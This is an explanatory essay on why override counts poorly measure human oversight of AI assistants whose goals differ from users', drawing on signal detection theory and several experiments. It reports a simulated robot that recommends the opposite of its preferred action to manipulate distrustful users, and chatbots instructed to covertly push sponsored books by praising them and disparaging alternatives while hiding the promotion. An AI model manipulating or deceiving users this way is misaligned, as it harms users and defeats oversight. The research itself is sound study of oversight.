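# Overriding an AI assistant that pursues a different goal, and what override counts say about human oversight

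## What an override is and what counting overrides can show

An AI assistant either recommends an action to a person or takes an action that the person can undo. Route planners, diagnostic aids, shopping chatbots and coding agents all work this way. Each has an optimisation target, which is the quantity its builders or operators have set it to maximise or minimise, such as travel time or sales. The user's aims may differ from that target. The usual safeguard is the override, in which the user rejects, reverses or replaces what the assistant recommended or did. Organisations often count overrides, and people tend to treat a substantial count as proof that humans are in charge.

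Suppose a route planner that minimises travel time sends a driver over a mountain pass on a January evening because the pass is four minutes quicker than the valley road. The driver has two children in the back and would gladly take the slower road to avoid the ice. The planner is working correctly, but there is a goal conflict, a difference between the assistant's optimisation target and what its user wants.

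Suppose instead that the planner sends the driver to a bridge that closed last week. That is an error, because a route over a closed bridge doesn't save any time. Better maps fix errors, but they don't fix a goal conflict and can make it worse, because a planner with finer data will find more evenings on which the pass saves four minutes. The error is also easier for the driver to recognise, since a barrier across the bridge shows that the route is wrong. To recognise the goal conflict, the driver has to know or guess what the planner minimises, and then see that tonight's route gives up something the driver cares about more.

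A driver who gets the icy route might override it by taking the valley road. Another might not notice the ice, because the screen shows the pass only as a blue line. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, often causes this. A third might see the snow symbol, hesitate, and go anyway because they are late and the software is usually right. A fourth might have already deleted the app after too many bad trips at night.

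The planner's log records drivers who didn't notice and drivers who noticed but complied in the same way, as acceptances. The driver who deleted the app isn't in the log at all. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations the user could have overridden, so people who leave drop out of both numbers. Imagine 100 drivers who make equally many trips. Twenty of them hate the pass and override half their routes, and the other eighty never override. The rate is 10%. If the twenty stop using the planner, the rate falls to zero, which could suggest that every driver is satisfied.

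### Four outcomes behind one number

Leave aside why a recommendation is bad for the user, whether through error or goal conflict. The user can reject or accept it, and can do the same with a good one, which makes four outcomes. The hit rate is the share of bad recommendations that the user overrides. The false-alarm rate is the share of good recommendations that the user overrides. The base rate is the share of all recommendations that are bad. Together they fix the override rate:

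override rate = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose two reviewers are given the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are bad. One is skilled and rejects 91% of the bad recommendations and 1% of the good ones. The other rejects one recommendation in ten at random, without reading any.

| Outcome | Skilled reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendation rejected (hit) | 91 | 10 |
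| Bad recommendation accepted (miss) | 9 | 90 |
| Good recommendation rejected (false alarm) | 9 | 90 |
| Good recommendation accepted | 891 | 810 |
| Overrides in total | 100 | 100 |

Both override 10% of the time. A reviewer could also reach 10% without catching any bad recommendations, by accepting all 100 of them and rejecting 100 of the 900 good ones. The agreement rate adds no information because, with only two choices, it is one minus the override rate.

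Trends in override rates are as hard to interpret as levels. If the skilled reviewer's override rate drops from 10% to 2.8% over a year, the assistant may have improved, with the base rate falling from 10% to 2% and the reviewer as attentive as before. Or the assistant may be no better and the reviewer may be paying far less attention, so that the hit rate has fallen from 91% to 19%. Either change would produce the 2.8% rate, and the override log contains nothing to show which one happened.

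*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) asks auditors to look at rejection and correction rates, but warns that a high correction rate is not in itself a sign of desirable oversight. It recommends reading the rates alongside case reviews, the reasons for each rejection and the time reviewers spent. To measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, someone has to know which recommendations were bad. Sometimes an answer key already exists, and sometimes testers create one, for example by inserting known faults into code to see whether a programmer catches them.

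### Telling good from bad, and being readier to reject

A driver who skidded last week may reject more routes this week without having become better at judging roads. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise, and it offers a way to measure how readily the driver rejects routes separately from how well the driver tells good routes from bad ones.

The reviewer forms some impression of how suspicious each recommendation looks. Picture the impressions as points along a line. Good recommendations bunch towards the low end and bad ones towards the high end, each group in a bell curve, and the curves usually overlap. The reviewer sets a cut-off somewhere on the line and rejects whatever falls beyond it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off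 relative to the midpoint between the peaks. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A high c means reluctance to reject, and a negative one means readiness. The skilled reviewer in the table has a d′ of about 3.7 and a c of about 0.5. The random reviewer has a c of about 1.3 and a d′ of exactly zero. (One practical snag is that a reviewer who sees only a few bad items often catches all or none of them, which makes z infinite. The standard repair adds one half to each count, but a trustworthy estimate still takes a good many items.)

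Most real reviewers are worse at telling good recommendations from bad. Given the same 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and a cautious cut-off (c = 1.46) rejects 24 of the 100 bad ones and 12 of the 900 good ones, an override rate of 3.6%. If the cut-off moves to zero, the same reviewer rejects 77 bad ones and 204 good ones. The override rate is now 28%, nearly eight times as high, although the reviewer's ability to tell good from bad has not changed.

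So which cut-off is right? It depends on what mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard rule. Reject when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one, where

β = (share good ÷ share bad) × (stakes on a good item ÷ stakes on a bad item)

and the stakes are the value of handling that kind of item correctly plus the cost of handling it wrongly. With a 10% base rate and equal stakes, β is 9. For the reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, that works out as the cautious cut-off, so letting three-quarters of the bad recommendations through is the best this person can do. If the stakes on a bad recommendation are nine times as high, β is 1 and the cut-off belongs at zero. The same person with the same assistant ought to override 3.6% of the time in one job and 28% in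 another. For a driver weighing ice against four minutes, it is obvious which way the cut-off should move. Over-reliance, on this account, is a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion is one too strict.

People's criteria do shift while their sensitivity stays put. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw an AI verdict that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no verdict. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. The criterion did: everyone who saw a verdict needed less evidence to declare a theme present, while people who explored without one stayed close to those working alone. Knowing more about the task raised a person's sensitivity and had no effect on the criterion. (The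 "signal" here was a theme, not a bad recommendation, so the experiment is about standards of evidence in general. Each person also did only twenty trials.)

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a starker version with AI reviewers. It gave five language models recommendations to accept or reject, half of them deliberately wrong. Some came with no account of how they had been checked, and others with accounts that varied in how elaborate they were. When the models could not tell which option each piece of evidence described, they rejected 39% of correct recommendations that had no account and 60% of those with the most elaborate one. They already rejected 99% of wrong recommendations without an account, so that rate could hardly rise. The overall rejection rate rose from roughly 69% to 80%, and nearly all the extra rejections were of correct recommendations. No humans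 took part, so the result illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence about people.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews. When a person's first judgement disagreed with the AI's, the person rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but accepted correct advice only 34% of the time. People mostly kept their first judgement. If rejecting wrong advice is a hit and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm, the hit rate was 80% and the false-alarm rate 66%, which makes d′ a little over 0.4. In these disagreements the AI was right more often than wrong, so about 57% of the overrides rejected a correct answer.

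Berger and colleagues also simulated an arrangement in which a human and the AI judge separately and a second human breaks ties. The tiebreakers rejected wrong AI answers in only 47% of disagreements, far below 80%, but they sided with correct ones 71% of the time. There were fewer overrides, and overall accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher.

All of this assumes that someone can tell which recommendations were bad. A biopsy can settle that for a skin lesion, but in a goal conflict the answer depends on the user. The icy pass is a bad recommendation for the parent and quite possibly a good one for a paramedic with snow chains. The base rate therefore depends on both the assistant and the user, and one assistant can have a base rate of 2% with some users and 40% with others. Sensitivity is probably also lower when the assistant's goal is undisclosed, because the user has less information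 to judge by.

### Conditions for effective oversight

A sharp eye and a sensible cut-off still aren't enough if the stop button doesn't work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
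- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a mind-numbing job can prevent.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests.

They think the first three amount to moral responsibility, so they sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

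Overrides can accumulate even when any of these is missing. Someone could repeatedly press a disconnected stop button, which Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. In another of their examples, a racist who oversees university admissions overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That overseer has plenty of causal power and logs many overrides. They also mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs in order to feel needed. An overseer who must file a report after every override, on the other hand, may let a bad output stand.

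The driver on the pass can steer and wants to arrive alive, but lacks epistemic access. I expect this is typical of goal conflicts, where the most important fact to know is the assistant's goal.

 

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits oversight into monitoring and intervening. It follows *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) in treating monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Monitoring needs available cues and an overseer who notices them and reads them correctly. It can fail because a snow symbol is three menus deep and so isn't available to the driver, or because the driver sees the symbol but takes it for a decoration. Intervening needs someone with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available.

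Their measure of success is a lower likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's data protection supervisor similarly interprets "effective" as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025). Neither definition mentions the number of overrides, although the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override them, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) sets out. Override counts are attractive largely because they take little effort to collect, whereas measuring outcomes takes a lot of resources. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between simple checklists that may not work and resource-intensive empirical tests.

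Gaube and colleagues think of oversight as a deliberate activity by people whom an organisation has assigned and trained for it, though they allow that one person can be both user and overseer. A driver using a route planner has not been appointed to oversee it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that the line between user and overseer blurs when AI agents stop to ask for approval.

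### A comparison case with a shared goal

A quiz with AI teammates is a useful baseline because people can look up the correct answers afterwards. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players, in nine teams, played 24 games alongside 16 AI agents. Players and agents scored together by answering correctly, so their goals did not conflict. On the bonus questions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and chose a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions on whether to adopt an AI answer, each with a record of the team's unaided attempt.

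Teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the agents and 81.7% afterwards. An agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and even a perfect judge of which agent to follow would have reached only 77.6%. Teams wrongly accepted AI answers, giving up a correct answer of their own for an incorrect one, in 1.7% of the relevant cases. They wrongly rejected them, failing to adopt a correct AI answer when their own was wrong, in 3.9%. (The conference version of the paper has 1.5% and 3.7%.)

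Those figures are very low partly because of their denominators. The 1.7% covers only cases in which the team already had the right answer. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in one. It then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was correct in 73.4% of these cases. A team that starts without an answer and accepts a wrong one has taken bad advice, but the definition of over-reliance excludes it. The averages also include situations in which teams did much worse. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

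Gor and colleagues report that only 7.7% of final answers differed from both agents' answers. When the two agents disagreed, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Teams got better at telling good answers from bad, which has little to do with how ready they were to reject answers. The 7.7% figure alone makes the players look docile because it doesn't measure that improvement.

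On the tossup questions, where agents buzzed in on their own, a team could also mute an agent for the rest of the game. After the opening words of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, although 73% of the mutings came later than the ideal moment. The players got direct feedback because they lost points for wrong buzzes, whereas a driver who takes the icy pass and gets home safely learns almost nothing about whether the planner's advice was good.

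## A robot that weighs safety against speed differently from its human partner

The trivia players shared a score with their AI teammates, but in the game that Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) built for *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a recommender can optimise for something other than what the player wants. The player controls a soldier who searches 40 sites in a town for threats. Before each site, a drone reports how likely a threat is, and the recommender advises either sending in an armoured robot first or going in without it. The player makes the final choice. Deploying the robot takes about 15 seconds, but a soldier who meets a threat without it loses 5 points of health.

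Players had to keep the soldier safe and also finish quickly, and it was up to them how much health a minute was worth. Bhat and colleagues describe the player and the recommender with two reward functions, formulas that score each outcome:

player's reward = −w(player) × health lost − (1 − w(player)) × time lost

recommender's reward = −w(rec) × health lost − (1 − w(rec)) × time lost

A weight of 1 means only health matters, and a weight of 0 means only time matters. The goal conflict is the gap between the robot's weight and the human's.

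In simulations before the experiment, Bhat and colleagues set the cost of meeting a threat unprotected at 10 units of health and the cost of a deployment at 10 units of time. If the chance of a threat is d, going in unprotected has an expected cost of 10 × w × d, and deploying costs 10 × (1 − w). Deploying is therefore better when

d > (1 − w) ÷ w

A player with a weight of 0.8 wants the armoured robot wherever the chance of a threat is above 25%. For a recommender with a weight of 0.5, the chance would have to be above 100%, so going in without the robot always scores at least as well. The two agree about a site with a 10% chance of a threat and disagree about one with a 60% chance. A player with a weight of 0.3 also has a different goal from this recommender, but they never disagree about deploying the robot, because neither would do it.

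So the number of overrides depends on which sites come up as well as on how far apart the goals are. In the simulations, mismatched weights reduced trust only a little when each site had a 30% chance of a threat, but a lot when the chance was 70%. Trust could also fall when the goals didn't conflict. When the player and recommender were both extremely cautious, the armoured robot was often sent into an empty building. The simulated player judged advice by its outcome, so each wasted deployment lowered its trust in the recommender.

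### More agreement, much the same choices

Twenty-four students at the University of Michigan each played three missions, with a different recommender each time. The order varied between players, and they didn't know which recommender they had.

The non-learner treated the player's weights as identical to its own. The non-adaptive learner estimated the player's weights from their choices to predict their trust and behaviour, but still optimised for its own fixed weights. The adaptive learner also estimated the player's weights, and optimised for that estimate.

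The researchers chose the fixed weights without any information about the players. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), which reports a 12-person version of the experiment, explains that they started with a uniform distribution, in which every health weight is equally likely, and used it to set the weights of the two recommenders that didn't adapt. The average of that distribution is 0.5, and most people in this game give health a higher weight.

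| Average per mission | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Override rate | 30% | 28% | 11% |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Players rated their trust on a slider after every site. Performance combines the percentages of health and time left at the end, weighted by the preference the player stated before the mission. Agreement, trust and workload differed significantly between the recommenders, but performance did not. With only 24 players, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in performance.

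Bhat and colleagues attribute the fall from 30% to 11% to a better match between recommendations and players' choices, not to players becoming more compliant. The drone's report usually gave players enough information to decide for themselves, and they made very similar choices whichever recommender they had. Only the adaptive learner matched those choices. Suppose a player deploys the armoured robot at the same 20 of 40 sites in every mission. If the recommender advises deployment at 8 of those 20 sites and nowhere else, the player overrides it at 12 sites, or 30% of the time. If it advises deployment at 16 of them and nowhere else, the player overrides it at 4 sites, or 10% of the time, while making the same choices.

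Learning a player's values barely increased agreement with the recommender until the recommender acted on those values. Although the non-adaptive learner estimated what the player wanted, players agreed with it an average of only 0.5 more times per mission than with the non-learner.

Players trusted the two recommenders that didn't adapt less and found working with them more frustrating, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. But they may not have recognised a goal conflict. A player who sees the recommender advise against armour at a dangerous site could conclude that it cares too little about health, or that it is bad at judging danger. Neither the trust slider nor an override shows which conclusion the player reached.

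An earlier experiment with 30 students from the same university shows how much depended on the starting weights. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) first ran their learning method on data from previous players of the game. They set the recommenders' starting weights from the result, a realistic estimate of what such students want, which leaned towards saving health. Agreements were 36.0 for both the non-learner and the adaptive learner, and 35.3 for the non-adaptive learner. Trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 for all three. Adapting brought no benefit because the starting weights already left hardly any conflict between the robot and the students.

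The non-learner's override rate was 10% in the first experiment and 30% in the second. The players were different people drawn from the same pool, so the rate was probably lower in the first experiment because the designers had guessed the players' values better.

Contrary to expectation, players in the 30-student experiment said they would be less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner, rating them 3.7 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments made the adaptive learner harder to predict. Players had overridden each recommender about four times in 40, so the override counts did not reveal the difference in willingness to rely on them.

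### Trust or coincidence

The recommenders needed some way to predict whether a player would follow their advice. They used this formula:

chance of accepting = t + (1 − t) × q

Trust, t, is the probability that the player follows the recommendation without making an independent decision. Otherwise the player decides alone, and q is the probability that this decision matches the recommendation. An override happens when the player decides alone and disagrees with the recommendation, so its probability is (1 − t) × (1 − q).

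The value of q comes from the player's reward function. The model treats people as noisily rational, meaning that a player is more likely to pick an option that is better by their own weights, but never certain to. The rationality coefficient, κ, sets the amount of noise. At κ = 0 the player picks either option with equal probability, and as κ grows the player becomes nearly certain to pick the better one.

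Players gave the non-learner an average trust of 0.42. If their independent decisions matched its advice half the time, the chance of acceptance is

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71

which predicts about 28 agreements in 40, almost exactly what happened. But suppose that players had no trust at all and that their own judgement matched the advice 71% of the time. Then the chance of acceptance is 0 + 1 × 0.71, and the prediction is again 28 in 40. In the first scenario players follow blindly at about 17 sites and might as well toss a coin at the rest. In the second they think for themselves at every site. Anyone who wants to know whether humans are in control would care a great deal about which it was, and the agreement count fits both equally well.

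(These sums use averages, whereas trust and q vary from site to site, so they are only approximate.)

The stability of players' choices suggests that they judged for themselves. If they had followed blindly at 40% or more of sites, changing the recommender would have changed their choices wherever the recommendations differed. Bhat and colleagues infer that players' choices changed very little. The slider probably measured how good players thought the advice was, and a person can think well of advice and still check it.

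The predicted number of agreements also depends on what a distrustful person does. The formula assumes that they ignore the advice and use their own judgement, which researchers call disuse. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compares this with a person who does the opposite of what the robot suggests. If distrustful people do the opposite, the chance of acceptance equals t, and a trust of 0.42 predicts 17 agreements in 40 instead of 28.

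Guo and colleagues simulated a robot advising a person who would do the opposite of what it recommended if they didn't trust it. When trust was low, the robot deliberately recommended the opposite of the action that scored best on its own goal, so that the person would reject the advice and take that action. In a log, each override would look like human independence, although the robot's plan depended on it. Adding a reward for gaining trust removed the behaviour. No real people took part, and it isn't clear how many would behave this way. Still, the simulation shows that an override can serve the goal the system is optimising for.

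### Working out what someone wants from their overrides

The adaptive learner uses Bayes' rule to estimate the player's health weight from their acceptances and overrides. It starts with a probability for each possible weight. After each choice, it multiplies each probability by how likely that choice would be if the weight were correct, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The multiplier is t + (1 − t) × q for an acceptance and (1 − t) × (1 − q) for an override. The estimate is the average of the resulting distribution.

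Suppose the weight is either 0.5 or 0.8, and the recommender starts by giving each a 50% probability. The drone reports a 60% chance of a threat, and the recommender advises going in without armour. The costs are those used in the simulation, and κ = 1.

- If the weight is 0.5, going in unprotected has an expected cost of 3 and deploying costs 5. The player, deciding alone, would reject the advice about 12% of the time.
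- If the weight is 0.8, going in unprotected has an expected cost of 4.8 and deploying costs 2. The player would reject the advice about 94% of the time.

The player overrides. Trust does not affect the result, because the factor (1 − t) is the same for both weights and cancels out. The override is nearly eight times as likely under a weight of 0.8 as under the other weight, so the probability that the weight is 0.8 rises from 50% to 89%. A non-adaptive learner would make this update and then give the same advice at the next site like this one.

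If the player accepts instead, the result depends heavily on trust. With no trust, the probability that the player's health weight is 0.8 falls from 50% to 6%, since someone who cared that much about health would hardly ever choose to go in unprotected. It falls only to 33% with a trust of 0.42, and to 48% with a trust of 0.9. A player with high trust accepts almost everything, so their acceptances give almost no information about what they want.

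Recording each choice alongside the drone's report gives more information than a total, because two players with 28 agreements each could show completely different patterns. Acceptance should vary sharply with the reported danger if players decide for themselves, but stay high even where the advice looks reckless if they mostly defer.

Sites where the threat is uncertain are the most useful for learning how a person weighs safety against speed. At a site with a 1% chance of a threat, almost everyone goes in unprotected, so the choice reveals little about anyone's weights. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) statistically analyzes the general problem, in which an observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions and tries to infer how they trade one kind of mistake against another. It proves that the trade-off is easier to identify when the decisions are more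 uncertain. Uncertain decisions also let the observer recover the person's exact preferences without assuming that the person decides optimally.

Inferring what people want from what they do still requires an assumption about how they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into actions. A player who keeps sending in the armoured robot may value the soldier's health and choose sensibly, or may want the soldier hurt and consistently choose actions that work against that goal. Watching more missions doesn't help, because both accounts predict the same choices in all of them.

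Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second account as contrived, because reversing both the goal and the competence adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The assumption that people mostly try to get what they want and partly succeed does rule it out. The recommender makes this assumption by using a κ above zero. The assumption is reasonable, but it is an input to the calculation, and no amount of override data can confirm it.

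### How often corrections are right

Researchers can at least measure how far people succeed if they have an independent standard to compare with. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three handling tasks. They could take over the arm with a hand controller whenever they thought it was failing or making no progress. The study recorded about 2,000 attempts at the tasks. As the standard, the researchers trained a separate expert program on each task and used it to estimate how soon an action would lead to success.

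By this standard, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30% of the periods when a person had control, the arm ended up further from success than it started. People also did worse when correcting the robot than when demonstrating a task from the start. Their corrective actions implied a path to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the expert's, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations.

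Participants tended to take over when the robot's recent progress had stalled, even though its current action was about as good as at other times. An override is therefore often a response to the last several seconds, and a system that attributes it to the latest action will learn the wrong lesson.

The standard rewards only reaching the goal quickly. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often favoured a different way of doing the task from the one the robot settled on, such as grasping an object from the other side. A person who moved slowly out of care for the object would also score badly. With only eight participants and a standard that measures speed, the study can't establish how often people are wrong about what they want. It does show that a correction can be a poor guide to the best action even when everyone agrees on the goal.

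The Bayesian result depends on how reliable the player is. With κ = 1, one override raised the probability of a high health weight from 50% to 89%. With κ = 0.1, the player picks the better option only 55% to 57% of the time, towards the low end of what Teegavarapu and colleagues measured, and the same override raises the probability to just 56%. A system that overestimates how reliable its users are will become too confident about their values after a few overrides.

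Teegavarapu and colleagues' own learning method treats corrections as hints. The robot gets a small bonus for trying what the person did, and keeps the behaviour only if it leads to success. They tested it on a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket. The method succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the best rival method, which copied people's corrections more directly, never completed the task. People also had to intervene less during training.

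Neither an override nor the absence of one proves whether the robot was right. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 trials of placing coloured shapes into matching holes. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for some participants and 25% for others. People supervising the less reliable arm more often let failures go uncorrected, while those supervising the more reliable arm made more unnecessary corrections. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the more reliable arm too much and miss its failures.

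Participants had both a lower hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate with the robot that failed more often. Both effects bring the two robots' override rates closer together than the difference in their quality warrants. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them money, so indifference is not an obvious explanation.

Override logs could record when a person steps in, as well as how often. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that the timing of a person's correction helps a robot infer early on where the person is trying to move it, beyond what it can infer from the direction of the push. Timing did little to help the robot identify the goal more precisely.

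### Choosing from a shortlist

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* that an assistant whose preferences differ from the user's can sometimes leave the user better off than one that shares them. Until now, a goal conflict has appeared only as a harm to the user, which overrides may or may not repair.

In their model, the assistant ranks all the options and shows the user the top few, and the user picks a favourite. Users perceive their true preferences imperfectly, so they sometimes pick an option they would have ranked lower with better information.

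In Song and colleagues' example, Alice is choosing between three routes, A, B and C, listed in her true order of preference. Only A is of any value to her. A and B look alike, and 10% of the time she mistakenly ranks B above A. She never mistakes C for the best, so when choosing alone she takes A 90% of the time. If Google Maps shows her only A and C, she has nothing to confuse A with and picks it every time.

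An assistant that shared Alice's preferences exactly would have shown her A and B, and she would still have gone wrong 10% of the time. Extending the example to a third planner, and counting it as an override whenever Alice takes a route other than the planner's favourite, gives this:

| Planner's ranking | Routes shown | Alice takes her best route | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (same as Alice's) | A and B | 90% | 10% |
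| A, C, B | A and C | 100% | 0% |
| B, C, A | B and C | 0% | 0% |

The planner that serves Alice best and the one that serves her worst both have an override rate of zero. The only overrides occur with the planner that shares her preferences, and all of them are mistakes.

Song and colleagues' first theorem generalises the example. It compares an assistant that ranks two options in the user's order with a copy that differs only in that those two options have swapped places. The user does better with the copy if both options are among those the user values least, but worse if one of them is the user's favourite. The swap makes the better of the two options less likely to appear on the shortlist and the worse one more likely. This harms the user when the better option is their favourite, because they are less likely to be offered it. When neither option is worth having, the swap helps because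 the worse one is easier to reject, so the user is more likely to pick something good.

If a user cares only about the single best option, the ideal assistant ranks that option first and all the others in the reverse of the user's order. The worst assistant puts the user's favourite last and otherwise keeps the user's order. It agrees with the user about nearly every pair of options, so agreement between two rankings is a poor measure of how much harm a goal conflict does.

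Song and colleagues show that, under one standard model of noisy choice, a swap harms the user if the options involved are both close to the top, or if the user's perception is very poor. The model also assumes that the on-screen order of the options has no influence, which they concede is almost certainly false. The helpful assistant in the example must also be able to identify Alice's favourite option. A planner that minimises travel time would list her favourite only if it happened to be fast.

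Bhat and colleagues' game had only two actions, so a player who disagreed with the recommender about armour could always get the action they wanted by rejecting the recommendation. A shortlist removes that guarantee. If Alice's shortlist contains only B and C, she can reject either in favour of the other, but she can't choose A, however good her judgement is, because she doesn't see it.

The problem gets worse when one assistant serves many people. Song and colleagues say an assistant provides uplift when every type of user does better with it than alone. If users disagree strongly about what is best, uplift is possible only when the list has room for everyone's favourite. Suppose 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite. An assistant that maximises total benefit will follow the majority's preference completely, and the minority may end up worse off than if they had chosen alone.

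Song and colleagues also ran simulations based on about 5,000 people's rankings of types of sushi, in which a menu offered three of five types. Once the simulated diners were good enough at recognising their favourites, further improvement reduced the number who benefited from any fixed menu. Removing options helps people less when they already know what they want, and hurts them more if it removes the one they would have chosen.

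A user given a shortlist will find a missing option only if they suspect that something is missing and look elsewhere. A planner might offer the parent on the January evening two mountain passes and leave out the valley road because it is the slowest route. The parent can compare the passes, reject the icier one and feel that they chose carefully. If the planner had ranked the icier pass first, its log will record the parent's choice as an override.

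## Shopping and investment chatbots paid to promote a product

A shopping chatbot chooses which options a person sees, like the planner that shows a driver only two passes. It also writes the description of each option, so whoever controls it can steer a choice without leaving anything off the list. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how well such steering works when the chatbot is optimised to sell particular products.

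They ran two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each person picked one book, to receive later, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The software marked a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored. It chose them at random, so people who paid no attention to the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. There were five conditions:

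- Search: people typed queries into an ordinary search page. Two of the ten books on each page were sponsored, and they sat at the top without a label.
- Plain chatbot: a language model asked what the person wanted and showed five books at a time. The sponsored one came first, but every book kept its catalogue description.
- Persuading chatbot: the layout was the same, but the researchers instructed the model to write its own descriptions, push the sponsored book hard and never reveal that it was doing so.
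- Labelled chatbot: the model still had instructions to persuade, but the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each of these.
- Concealing chatbot: the model had instructions to persuade without arousing suspicion, for instance by keeping all the descriptions to a similar length.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, picked at random: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. Differences between the models were not statistically significant.

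| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Override rate | Said they noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 77.6% | 11.7% |
| Plain chatbot | 26.8% | 73.2% | 10.7% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| Concealing chatbot | 40.7% | 59.3% | 14.6% |

The override rate here is the share of people who chose an unsponsored book. For search it is 77.6%, but choosing at random would give 80%, so the high rate isn't evidence of independent judgment. Most of the people it counts had nothing to resist, because putting a book at the top of the page hardly affected anyone's choice.

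Chatting in itself made little difference, since people did not choose the sponsored book significantly more often with the plain chatbot than with search. The increase came from the instruction to persuade. If a fifth of people would have chosen the sponsored book anyway, the chatbot with that instruction persuaded about half of the rest.

It did this partly with praise. Sponsored books got superlatives nearly every time, and their descriptions ran 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare. But the two habits that best predicted a sponsored choice concerned the other books: the models attached caveats and warnings to them, or described them so flatly that nobody would want to read them. A reader who asked for a war novel might get a glowing paragraph about one and a line like a library label about the next. (These are correlations, since each model picked its tactics to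 suit the conversation.)

### Noticing the promotion

After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% said yes, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Some of the yes answers in the table probably reflect general wariness, since 11.7% of people in the search condition also said yes but did little better than guessing at naming the sponsored books. The concealment worked, because the share who suspected the concealing chatbot, 14.6%, was not reliably higher than the share who suspected search or the plain chatbot.

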